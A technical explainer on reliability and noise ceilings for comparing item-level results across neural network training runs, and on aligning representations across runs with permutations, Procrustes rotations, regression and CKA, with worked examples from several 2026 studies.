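Training runs with similar average scores can disagree on many individual items, as the PolyPythias runs did on multiple-choice questions. If retraining a model only partly reproduces its item-by-item results, those results can't agree perfectly with another model's either. The reliability ceiling is the highest agreement possible given this variation between runs.

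### Recipe-wide values and run-specific noise

Suppose a researcher trains $K$ networks from one recipe, fits a probe to each, and records every probe's output for the same held-out statements. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe such data with a simple model. The value for item $i$ in run $s$ is

$$\hat{\theta}_{i,s} = \theta_i^* + e_{i,s}$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the recipe-wide value, the average over all the runs the recipe could produce, and $e_{i,s}$ is the run-specific noise. The value can be a probe's output, its error, or the similarity between two sentences' representations. A single activation works only if the researcher first aligns the networks, because the 200th number in one run's representations may not correspond to the 200th in another's.

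Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the recipe-wide values across items and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The reliability of a single run is the recipe-wide share of the total variance:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau^2 = 0.64$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.36$, the reliability is 0.64. The expected correlation between the outputs of two runs is also 0.64, because the runs share only the recipe-wide part.

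Reliability depends on the test items as well as the training recipe. If the researcher replaced the statements with a more uniform set, $\tau^2$ might fall to 0.16, and with the same noise the reliability would be only 0.31. A comparison therefore needs a reliability estimate computed on its own test items.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from a table with one row per item and one column per run.

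1. Average each row, compute the variance of these averages, and multiply it by $K$. This is the mean square between items, MSB.
2. Compute the variance within each row and average it over the rows. This is the mean square within items, MSW.
3. Combine the two:

$$\hat{\rho}_1 = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (K-1)\,\text{MSW}}, \qquad \hat{\rho}_K = 1 - \frac{\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}}$$

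The first formula gives the reliability of a single run, and the second gives the reliability of the average over all $K$ runs. With five runs and the variances above, MSW is about 0.36 and MSB is about 0.36 + 5 × 0.64 = 3.56. The estimated reliability is then 0.64 for one run and 0.90 for the average of five.

Averaging raises reliability because it divides the noise variance by the number of runs and leaves the recipe-wide values unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of runs:

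$$\rho_K = \frac{K\tau^2}{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Single replicates sometimes have reliabilities this low. Li and Ni measured the difficulty of benchmark questions for several language models, using different prompt wordings and answer orders as replicates. The reliability of a single configuration was at most 0.65 for every model.

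These ICC formulas also count run-wide shifts as noise. For example, one run's probe might give every statement a slightly higher output than the others do. That increases MSW but doesn't change any correlation between runs. If such shifts had a variance of 0.36 in the five-run example, the single-run estimate would fall from 0.64 to about 0.44. To correct a correlation, the researcher should subtract each run's mean first or use a two-way ICC, which estimates the shifts separately.

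### From reliability to a ceiling

A run-independent predictor gives the same output for an item whichever run it is compared with. Human ratings are one example, and a formula based on sentence length is another. Such a predictor $P$ can't anticipate the noise of a new run, so it covaries only with the recipe-wide values. Its correlation with the values $X$ from a single run is therefore, on average,

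$$\operatorname{Corr}(P, X) = \operatorname{Corr}(P, X^*)\,\sqrt{\rho_1} \leq \sqrt{\rho_1}$$

where $X^*$ stands for the recipe-wide values. The square root appears because the noise increases the variance of $X$ by a factor of $1/\rho_1$, and a correlation divides by the standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.64, even a predictor that knew every recipe-wide value would correlate with a single run at only 0.80. Against the average of five runs, it could reach 0.95.

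When two models A and B are compared, both sets of values contain noise. If the two noises are independent, each lowers the correlation by its own factor:

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^*\sqrt{r_A r_B}$$

Here $r^*$ is the correlation between the two recipes' recipe-wide values, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities. Because $r^*$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't on average exceed $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, although a single pair of runs may by chance. Reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 give a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.72}$, about 0.85.

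Attenuation correction solves the same equation for $r^*$. If the outputs for A and B correlate at 0.68, the corrected correlation is 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. Li and Ni trace this correction to Spearman (1904) and the averaging formula to separate 1910 papers by Spearman and Brown.

The reliabilities must be those of the measurements the researcher correlates. If the researcher averages five runs of each model and correlates the averages, the reliabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.98 and the ceiling to 0.97. Dividing that correlation by the single-run ceiling of 0.85 would overcorrect it.

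The noise in one measure also has to be independent of the noise in the other. Li and Ni measured how difficult each training image was for a classifier in two ways, by the size of the prediction error early in training and by how much the probability of the correct class fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28, which inflates the observed correlation. Taking them from different runs avoided this. Across 50,000 images, the two measures then correlated at 0.64, and the correction raised this to 0.88.

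Separately trained models normally have independent noise, but a base model and its fine-tuned version don't because they share a pre-training run. Both may have features that another run of the same training recipe would lack, which can raise their agreement above the reliability ceiling.

### Noise-ceiling estimators from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use a model's activations to predict noisy brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the field has estimated the limit that noise places on prediction accuracy. Sahani and Linden introduced a measure of stimulus-related variance in 2002. In 2004, Hsu and colleagues divided a model's correlation by a ceiling calculated from split-half reliability.

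Researchers often leave out the square root in this calculation, a mistake that van Bree and colleagues described in 2025. A reliability of 0.64 limits a run-independent predictor to a correlation of 0.80 and an R² of 0.64. A predictor with a correlation of 0.72 has therefore reached 90% of its ceiling, but it would appear to have reached 113% if the square root were left out.

Maier and colleagues analysed five estimators. They define a trial as one recording of a response to the full set of stimuli, which corresponds to a training run here. The first two estimators in the table give the ceiling for an average over $n$ trials, and the other three give it for a single trial. The last two columns give each estimator's accuracy when all trials share one underlying signal and when the signal differs between trials, for instance because each trial comes from a different person.

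| Estimator | Method | Same signal in every trial | Different signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlate the averages of two halves of the trials, then apply Spearman–Brown and the square root | Accurate if the trials are equally noisy | Too low by an amount of order $1/n$ |
| Across-trial variance | Subtract the noise variance from the variance of the average | Accurate | Too low by an amount of order $1/n$ |
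| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate each trial with the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Stays too low |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlate each trial with the average of all trials | Usually approaches it from above | Can be too high or too low |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Predict each trial from the others by regression | Too low | Can reach the ceiling with enough trials and stimuli |

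The two estimators for averages are closely related. In the split-half method, a researcher with four runs would correlate the average of two runs with the average of the other two. At a single-run reliability of 0.64, that correlation is about 0.78. Spearman–Brown raises it to 0.88, the reliability of all four runs together, and the square root gives a ceiling of 0.94. The across-trial method reaches the same result without splitting the runs:

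$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) - \hat{\sigma}^2/n}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X})}}$$

Here $\bar{X}$ is the average over runs, and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within items. Once the researcher has subtracted each run's mean, the formula gives the square root of the ICC for the average. Maier and colleagues prefer it when the number of trials is odd, because splitting the trials would then give unequal halves. It also avoids averaging over many random splits.

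They tested their formulas on simulated recordings with known ceilings, then compared the pattern with three real datasets. In the real data, the split-half and across-trial estimates were nearly equal. In simulations where the signal differed between trials, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true single-trial ceiling with about eight or more trials, so it isn't a safe upper bound. The two estimators for averages can be too high when the signal is weak and there are few stimuli, because they replace negative variance estimates with zero, which removes chance errors in only one direction.

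When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting the normalised score as an interval. For example, a raw correlation of 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.80 give a normalised score between 0.60 and 0.75.

### Upper and lower bounds in similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares systems that share no coordinates. The researcher lists how much each system's responses differ between every pair of items, then correlates the lists across systems. Each list describes a system's geometry, which stays the same if its coordinates are rotated, so the researcher can compare two training runs without aligning them.

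Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, used the method to compare vision models with the scalp recordings (EEG) of 61 people looking at street scenes. Each person and each model had a list of 1,485 dissimilarities, one for each pair of the 55 scenes. They calculated two noise-ceiling bounds using a standard procedure by Nili and colleagues. The upper bound is the average correlation between each person's list and the mean of everyone's lists, and the lower bound leaves that person out of the mean. These correspond to the trial-to-mean and leave-one-out correlations, respectively, in the table above.

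If all the lists share one signal and have equally strong noise, both bounds follow from the reliability:

$$\text{lower} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_{n-1}}, \qquad \text{upper} = \sqrt{\rho_1 / \rho_n}$$

The lower bound is too low because the mean of the other lists still contains noise, and the upper bound is too high because the mean includes the list's own noise. With a single-list reliability of 0.64, the true ceiling for a run-independent predictor is 0.80, and both bounds approach it slowly as runs are added.

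| Number of lists | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The upper bound is most biased when the data are unreliable. If the lists are pure noise, the lower bound is zero, but each list still correlates with the mean at $1/\sqrt{n}$ because it makes up $1/n$ of that mean. With 61 people, this correlation is 0.128, which is the value Tan and Deng measured in the recordings from just before the images appeared, where the lower bound was 0.000. With five training runs, an upper bound of 0.45 would be consistent with no reproducible geometry.

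Tan and Deng therefore reported their results as percentages of the lower bound, which was 0.193 in their main time window. The best vision model correlated with individual people's geometries at 0.098, or 51% of that bound. They also corrected for attenuation in the model's correlation with the geometry averaged over everyone, which was 0.390. The averaged geometry had a reliability of 0.73, and dividing 0.390 by the square root of 0.73 gives 0.46. This is lower than 51% because dividing by a lower bound exaggerates the share. The model accounted for 21% of the reliable variance, which is the square of 0.46.

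A ceiling can also be too high because the lists share something irrelevant. Participants in the experiment saw the scenes in two blocks, and each scene was in the same block for everyone. Scenes from different blocks produced reproducibly different recordings, regardless of their content. Removing this difference reduced the ceiling's lower bound from 0.281 to 0.193. Sentence length could have the same effect in a comparison of language models. If every run represents long sentences differently from short ones, the runs will agree closely even if they share little about the property under study.

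### Ten refits on each vision backbone

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, calculated a ceiling for predictions of how authentic AI-generated images look to people. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on top of each of six frozen, pre-trained image networks (backbones) to predict the average rating from 25 people. They repeated this ten times, each time with new starting weights and a new split of the images into training and validation sets.

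The correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the participants was 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for all 25 participants, so predictions can correlate with the ratings at no more than 0.82. For each backbone, the reliability of the predictions was the average correlation over all 45 pairs of refits. The ceiling in the table combines the two reliabilities as $\sqrt{r_{\text{human}}\, r_{\text{model}}}$.

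| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Reliability of predictions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

ResNet152 was one of the two most reliable backbones but had nearly the lowest correlation with the ratings. Its refits made similar errors, so averaging more of them would hardly help. For all six backbones, most of the gap between the ceiling and 1 came from the unreliability of the human ratings. If the VGG predictions were perfectly reproducible, their ceiling would rise only from 0.74 to 0.82. Raising the reliability of the ratings to 0.90 would raise the ceiling to 0.85, but would take about 110 raters by the Spearman–Brown formula.

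The reliabilities also help explain why an ensemble did better than any single network. On a larger test set, the Barlow Twins refits had an average correlation of 0.64 with the ratings. Averaging ten of these refits would remove most of the variation between them, but should raise the correlation only to about 0.67. Averaging all 60 refits raised it to 0.73, so most of the gain probably came from combining different backbones.

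Only the small network on top was new each time, although Re Depaolini and Hasson describe these as independently trained variants. In effect, they refitted a nonlinear probe ten times. The reliability of 0.91 for ResNet152 doesn't measure how well the results would reproduce with a ResNet152 pre-trained from a different seed. If pre-training also adds variation, the ceilings are too high for claims about the architectures.

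Reliability can also differ between a network's predictions and the explanations of those predictions. Re Depaolini and Hasson produced heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. For DenseNet161, the predictions of different refits correlated at 0.90, but the most influential 5% of pixels overlapped by only 41% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. For VGG16, the predictions were less reliable but the overlap was 81%. A reliability ceiling computed from predictions therefore can't be used for explanations.

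Measuring reliability helped rule out noise as the explanation for low agreement between the backbones' heatmaps. With LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, maps from different refits on one backbone correlated at 0.76 to 0.88. Two backbones this reliable could correlate with each other at close to 0.8 or higher, but most correlations between backbones were low. The backbones thus seem to rely on different image regions, at least as LIME measures them.

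### Sentence samples as replicates

Vicidomini applied the ceiling to the geometry of truth in 14 small language models. The test statements covered 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or the maker of a product, with 60 true/false pairs for each. For every relation, Vicidomini found the direction that separates true from false statements, then computed the cosine between each pair of directions, which gave 528 numbers per model. These numbers can be correlated between models even though the models' activations have different coordinates.

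To estimate reliability, Vicidomini ran the analysis of each model on four samples of sentences and averaged the correlations over the six pairs of samples. Across the 14 models, reliability ranged from 0.586 to 0.871 with all relations included. Leaving out the relations on which a model could hardly separate true statements from false ones raised the range to 0.764–0.917. The largest change was for OLMo-2-1B, whose reliability rose from 0.586 to 0.905 with only 13 relations left. Its low reliability had come from the relations for which it had no clear truth direction, while the arrangement of the others was stable.

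Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models. Divided by each pair's ceiling, it averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. Vicidomini used different sentence samples for the two models in each comparison, because models tested on the same sentences share sampling noise. For the one pair where Vicidomini measured this effect, shared sentences raised agreement by 0.035.

The ceiling in this study is the highest agreement two fixed networks could reach, given a limited sample of sentences. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, because Vicidomini analysed only one network per model. Suppose the geometries of two training runs of the same recipe correlated at only 0.70, even with unlimited sentences. Two different recipes with that reliability could then agree at no more than 0.70 on average, so a corrected agreement of 0.70 between single networks would already be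 at the limit. If retrained copies correlated at 0.95 instead, the same agreement would be evidence of a real difference between the recipes.

Agreement averaged 0.861 between models from the same family and 0.786 between models from different families, a difference that Vicidomini puts at 3.8 standard errors. Differences in architecture and training data between families could explain the gap. Shared pre-training runs could also contribute, because some same-family pairs consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which may agree more closely because they inherited the same run-specific features. The standard error may also be too small, because each model appears in 13 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

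### When the ceiling is a bound

The reliability ceiling limits the correlation between two sets of item-level results when three conditions hold. The reliabilities must describe the same quantities, items and numbers of runs as the correlation. The noise in the two sets must be independent. The comparison must use the results without fitting anything new to the particular runs.

Vicidomini's geometry comparisons, which use sentence samples as replicates, meet these conditions for claims about fixed networks. The image study's ceiling applies to the correlation between existing predictions and human ratings. A ceiling does not necessarily limit other probe results, even those from the same networks.

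**Accuracy on external labels.** Suppose again that a representation has 100 numbers, each equally often +1 and −1. In every run, the first number matches the truth of the statement 95% of the time, so a probe that reads only that number has an accuracy of 0.95. The other 99 numbers depend on the statement differently in each run. The geometries of two runs therefore correlate at no more than about 0.01, because at most one number in 100 contributes the same differences to both. Dividing 0.95 by that reliability, or by its square root, would be meaningless.

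Tan and Deng found a similar separation in real models, though they compared the models' geometries with brain recordings, not with other training runs. The vision model that best predicted people's ratings of the street scenes (correlation 0.87) reached only 21% of the ceiling for agreement with the brain's geometry. Across 16 sets of image features, how well a set predicted the ratings was not reliably related to how well its geometry matched the brain's.

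The reliability of the probe's outputs is connected to its accuracy, but unlike the input ceiling, which applies to every possible probe, it doesn't limit what a better probe could achieve. If each run's outputs correlate with the labels at 0.95, the reliability of the outputs must be at least 0.95², or 0.90. A low reliability therefore shows that the current probes can't all be accurate. A different type of probe might be more accurate on the same networks, and its outputs would then be more reliable too.

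**Variance explained by a refitted model.** In an encoding analysis, researchers usually fit a new regression for each network. Suppose half of the numbers in a representation carry the sentence's subject and tense in every run, while the other half carry sentence length in one run and topic in the next. If all the numbers have the same variance and these properties are unrelated, one run's activations can explain 0.50 of the variance in the other's. A regression on the four properties can explain 1.0 in both runs, because the researcher refits its weights for each network.

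The 0.50 correctly measures what the two runs share, but it doesn't limit how much the named properties can explain. It would if the researcher fitted the regression to one run and tested it, unchanged, on another after aligning the two. The rule for a run-independent predictor would then apply, because a fixed regression can't adjust to whether the next run encodes sentence length or topic.

### Whether differences between runs are noise

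Li and Ni propose deciding before the analysis which sources of variation to average over. A source is a replicate if its levels are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name one. If the result does name a level, as in "accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt", the source is part of the question and each level needs its own analysis. They recommend separate analyses in doubtful cases, because the only harm in separating two conditions that agree is a less sensitive comparison.

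By this rule, the seed is a replicate when the claim is about a training recipe, such as "training on more code makes truth easier to read from the activations". The claim that truth is easy to read from one released network refers to a specific training run, even if nobody recorded its seed, so the seed is not a replicate there. A feature unique to that network is still a property of it, even if retraining would rarely reproduce it.

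Maier and colleagues make the same distinction when they define noise as variation that would not recur under the conditions that stay fixed within a trial. A frozen network gives almost exactly the same activations each time, so it has practically no noise in this sense. All the variation between its retrained copies counts as a difference in signal, and in that case their two estimators for averages come out too low. With five runs and a single-run reliability of 0.64, both estimators would give a ceiling of 0.95. A predictor that reflects only the training recipe can't be expected to exceed that ceiling, but one that has learned the peculiarities of these five networks could reach 1.

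Maier and colleagues note a similar choice in brain research. A ceiling for predicting recordings includes everything reproducible in each person. A ceiling for testing whether a model captures what human brains have in common should include only the shared signals, so it is lower.

Even for claims about a recipe, the average over runs may not be a useful target. Suppose half of the runs give each item some value and the other half give it the opposite value. The recipe-wide value of every item is then zero, and so is the reliability, even though the runs differ only in sign and any two correlate at exactly 1 or −1. Vicidomini encountered a milder version in an earlier analysis with eight relations. In three of six repetitions with new sentences, the table of cosines correlated negatively with the original, at −0.21 to −0.42. The method had given two or three of the truth directions the opposite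 sign, and reversing those signs produced correlations of 0.46 to 0.73.

Researchers can detect such cases by checking the correlation between every pair of runs before averaging. If the correlations fall into separate groups, the recipe probably produces several kinds of network, or the analysis contains an arbitrary choice like the sign. A single reliability value describes neither situation well. If the correlations are all similar but low, run-specific variation may still follow named properties of the text, as in the example with sentence length and topic. Encoding analyses of the individual runs can test this.

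## Aligning representations from different training runs

The same direction in activation space can mean different things in two training runs. This makes single activations, probe weights and sparse autoencoder features harder to compare between runs than probe outputs or sentence distances. Alignment makes them comparable by fitting a map that puts both runs' activations into common coordinates.

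### Why coordinate 17 has no fixed meaning

Networks from two training runs can represent truth equally well but in different coordinates. For example, the 17th number in one run's representations may be high for true statements and low for false ones. After retraining, the 17th number may depend on sentence length instead, while a combination of the 40th and 212th separates true from false.

Many networks compute their output scores from the last representation $h$ as $Wh + c$, where $W$ holds weights and $c$ holds constants. Li and Ni point out that rotating $h$ with a matrix $Q$ makes no difference if the weights rotate with it:

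$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) + c = Wh + c$$

The scores are identical, so the training loss doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to any invertible matrix, which can stretch the representation as well as rotate it. The coordinates a run learns depend partly on its random starting weights.

This freedom is often incomplete. Some layers set every negative number to zero, and a rotation would generally make some numbers negative, so the network can't produce every rotated version. In such a layer, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but mixing them usually doesn't. The neurons may therefore keep their individual meanings between training runs and change only their order.

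Researchers can compare probe scores across training runs without aligning the representations if they fit a new linear probe to each run, because the probe's weights can adjust to a rotation of the activations. The weights can also compensate fully for stretched activations, but only if probe training doesn't penalize large weights.

### A two-dimensional rotation

Suppose representations in run A have only two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is +1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones. Run B holds the same information, rotated by about 53 degrees:

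$$b_1 = 0.6a_1 - 0.8a_2, \qquad b_2 = 0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$$

| Statement | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| True, long | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| True, short | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| False, long | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) |
| False, short | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) |

Every column has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between two columns is the average product of their entries. For the first coordinates this is (−0.2 + 1.4 + 1.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.6, and the second coordinates also give 0.6. A rotation of 90 degrees would have lowered both correlations to 0. Computing reliability coordinate by coordinate would therefore make much of run A look like noise, even though run B contains all of run A's information.

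A probe that uses the sign of the first number classifies all four statements correctly in run A but only two in run B. Reversing the rotation fixes this because it recovers the first number from run A: $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2 = a_1$. For the true, long statement, this gives −0.12 + 1.12 = 1.

The effect is more extreme with many coordinates. If 512 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance are randomly rotated, the correlation between each coordinate and its rotated counterpart averages about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across rotations.

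### Permutations, rotations and regressions

Researchers have to estimate the map from data. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the centred activations of two runs, with one row per item and one column per coordinate. Researchers look for a matrix $M$ that brings $AM$ close to $B$, and methods differ in the constraints they place on $M$.

**Permutation matching** pairs each coordinate of one run with one coordinate of the other. The researcher computes the correlation for every pair, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This suits individual neurons, which may each be meaningful even though their order is arbitrary.

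**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows any rotation or reflection. It minimises $\lVert AR - B \rVert^2$ over matrices with $R^{\top}R = I$, and the solution takes four steps.

1. Expand the squared distance into $\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(R^{\top}A^{\top}B)$. Only the last term depends on $R$, because a rotation doesn't change lengths.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $A^{\top}B = USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries.
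3. Rewrite the trace as $\operatorname{tr}(ZS)$ with $Z = V^{\top}R^{\top}U$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity.
4. Solve for the rotation, which gives $R = UV^{\top}$.

In the example,

$$A^{\top}B = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 3.2 \\ -3.2 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are 4, and $R$ is exactly the rotation that produced run B from run A.

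**Linear regression** allows any matrix, and the best fit is $M = (A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}B$. The matrix can stretch, merge or drop directions, and the two networks can have different numbers of coordinates. The result depends on which network is used to predict the other. If A contains everything in B and more, A predicts B perfectly, but B can't predict all of A.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) requires no map. It compares how similar each pair of items is in one run with how similar the same pair is in the other:

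$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A^{\top}B \rVert^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A \rVert \, \lVert B^{\top}B \rVert}$$

For the two runs in the example, the numerator is 32 and each factor in the denominator is $4\sqrt{2}$, so CKA is 1. Rotations and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged, but uneven stretching doesn't.

Unrelated representations can have a CKA well above zero. Shi and colleagues give the expected CKA when the items of one run are randomly re-paired with those of the other. This baseline is the geometric mean of the two runs' effective numbers of dimensions, divided by one less than the number of items. If both runs have 100 effective dimensions, it is 0.20 with 501 items and 0.02 with 5,001. Reports of CKA should therefore include this baseline.

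### A more flexible map raises the ceiling

Suppose run B also represents truth three times as strongly, so that $a_1$ is tripled before the rotation. The table gives the share of run B's variance that each type of map from run A explains. The permutation and the rotation each include one overall scale factor.

| Map from A to B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.29 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.80 |
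| Any linear map | 1.00 |

The singular values of $A^{\top}B$ are now 12 and 4, and the sums of squares of $A$ and $B$ are 8 and 40, so the rotation gives $(12 + 4)^2/(8 \times 40) = 0.80$. CKA is 0.78. The ceiling on the data used for fitting can't fall as the maps become more flexible, because every permutation is an orthogonal matrix and every orthogonal matrix is a linear map.

Suppose a researcher regresses run B's activations on truth and sentence length, and the regression explains all of the variance. Dividing that by the rotation ceiling of 0.80 gives 125%, which is impossible for a share and arises only because the regression, unlike the rotation, could stretch the data. An explanation and its ceiling must therefore use the same class of map.

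Even then, a regression refitted to run B can exceed the ceiling, as in the earlier example with sentence length and topic. To avoid this, the researcher can use the alignment map to convert predictions from the regression fitted to run A into run B's coordinates, then compare them with run B's activations.

The right class of alignment maps depends on the claim. Claims about individual neurons allow only permutations, while claims about distances or angles also allow rotations. Claims about what an unpenalised linear probe can read allow any invertible linear map, because the probe's weights can compensate for any stretching.

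Shi and colleagues prove that representations from different training runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input using only linear layers, can differ by a stretch. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights determine how strongly each run stretches its representation. CKA between two runs then stays below 1 however much data they train on, although a linear regression could map one run's representation perfectly onto the other's when both train on the same sample. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, removes the difference in stretch, so the representations differ only by a rotation. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, and several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

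Flexible maps also overfit. For 512 coordinates, a linear map has 262,144 adjustable entries. When fitted on 512 items or fewer, it can normally reproduce run B's activations on those items exactly, even if the two runs are unrelated. Rotations are more constrained but can still overfit. For two unrelated sets of random activations with 512 coordinates and 5,000 items, the best rotation gives an average correlation of about 0.27 on those items and about zero on new ones.

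Researchers therefore need to fit the map on one set of items and measure agreement on another. Tokens from the same sentence, or rewordings of the same statement, belong in the same set. Researchers also need to use this split for the regression that serves as the explanation. A regression fitted on too little data can do worse than a rotation on new items.

### ResNet-18 before and after alignment

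Li and Ni trained the image classifier ResNet-18 three times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared the 512 numbers just before the output layer. They calculated per-dimension reliability by correlating each number with its counterpart in another run, then averaging over all 512 numbers and all pairs of runs. They fitted a Procrustes alignment on a random half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

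| Agreement between runs | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension reliability, no alignment | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Per-dimension reliability, after alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Reliability of distances between images | 0.823 | Not computed |
| CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

The ceiling for a run-independent predictor is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.003 gives a ceiling of about 0.05, and 0.813 gives 0.90. Without alignment, a researcher could have concluded that retraining preserves almost nothing, or that an explanation correlating at 0.05 with the activations was close to perfect.

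The aligned result hardly changed with the choice of run that supplied the common coordinates (0.812 to 0.814) or with the share of images used to fit the rotation (0.807 to 0.817 for shares of 25% to 75%). The distances between images agree across runs about as well as the aligned coordinates do. Computing these distances involves no fitted map, so this is good evidence that the alignment revealed existing agreement rather than creating it.

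The correlation of 0.003 doesn't show whether the networks had mixed their neurons or only reordered them, because either would put it near zero. A permutation match could have distinguished the two, but Li and Ni did not include one. The gap between 0.813 and 1 could come from information that differs between runs, stretching that a rotation can't undo, or both.

### One rotation between language models

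*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the stronger claim that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from a toy model with about 104,000 parameters, trained on bracket sequences, and from nine runs of Pythia-70m. Both models are tiny by current standards.

McCann tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one run works on another. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up one direction per active feature to reconstruct the activations. A negative explained variance, like a negative R², means that the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average.

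| Comparison between runs | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of best-matching decoder directions | 0.89 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal layer | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after one rotation | 0.976–0.990 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity without rotation | 0.03–0.51 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27–0.74 | 0.25–0.44 |

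The decoder figures are for the later layers of the bracket model and the middle layers of Pythia. In the bracket model, a single Procrustes rotation brought explained variance to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's performance on its own run. In Pythia, rotation recovered much of the explained variance, but less completely than in the bracket model. Reordering the coordinates would not have been enough, because the fitted rotations were hardly closer to permutations than random rotations are.

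The high explained variance is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In the bracket model, the same type of autoencoder reconstructed random noise with explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that matches only these statistics could therefore account for most of the recovery. The correlation of feature activity is a more demanding test, and in Pythia it rose only to between 0.25 and 0.44. The main text also doesn't describe a separate test batch for the rotation.

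The matching decoder directions make a random rotation unlikely. If run B's activations were a rotated copy of run A's, the decoder directions that reconstruct them should be rotated too. For 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the expected cosine of the best match is about 0.16, far below 0.91.

Shared starting weights might explain the match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that every autoencoder in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and that successful feature matching there probably depends on this. McCann trained and evaluated the autoencoders on 65,536 tokens per Pythia run, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion. If McCann's autoencoders also shared a seed, their decoders may have stayed similar because they moved little from the same starting point. The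 rotation result needs replication with different autoencoder seeds and separate test data.

### Retraining only the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in a network's activation space. Researchers can retrain the dictionary on the same network or retrain the network itself. If the network is the same, both dictionaries use the same coordinates, so a rotation of the activation space can't explain any disagreement between them. Only the order of the features is arbitrary.

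Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. About 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% for smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M.

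Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

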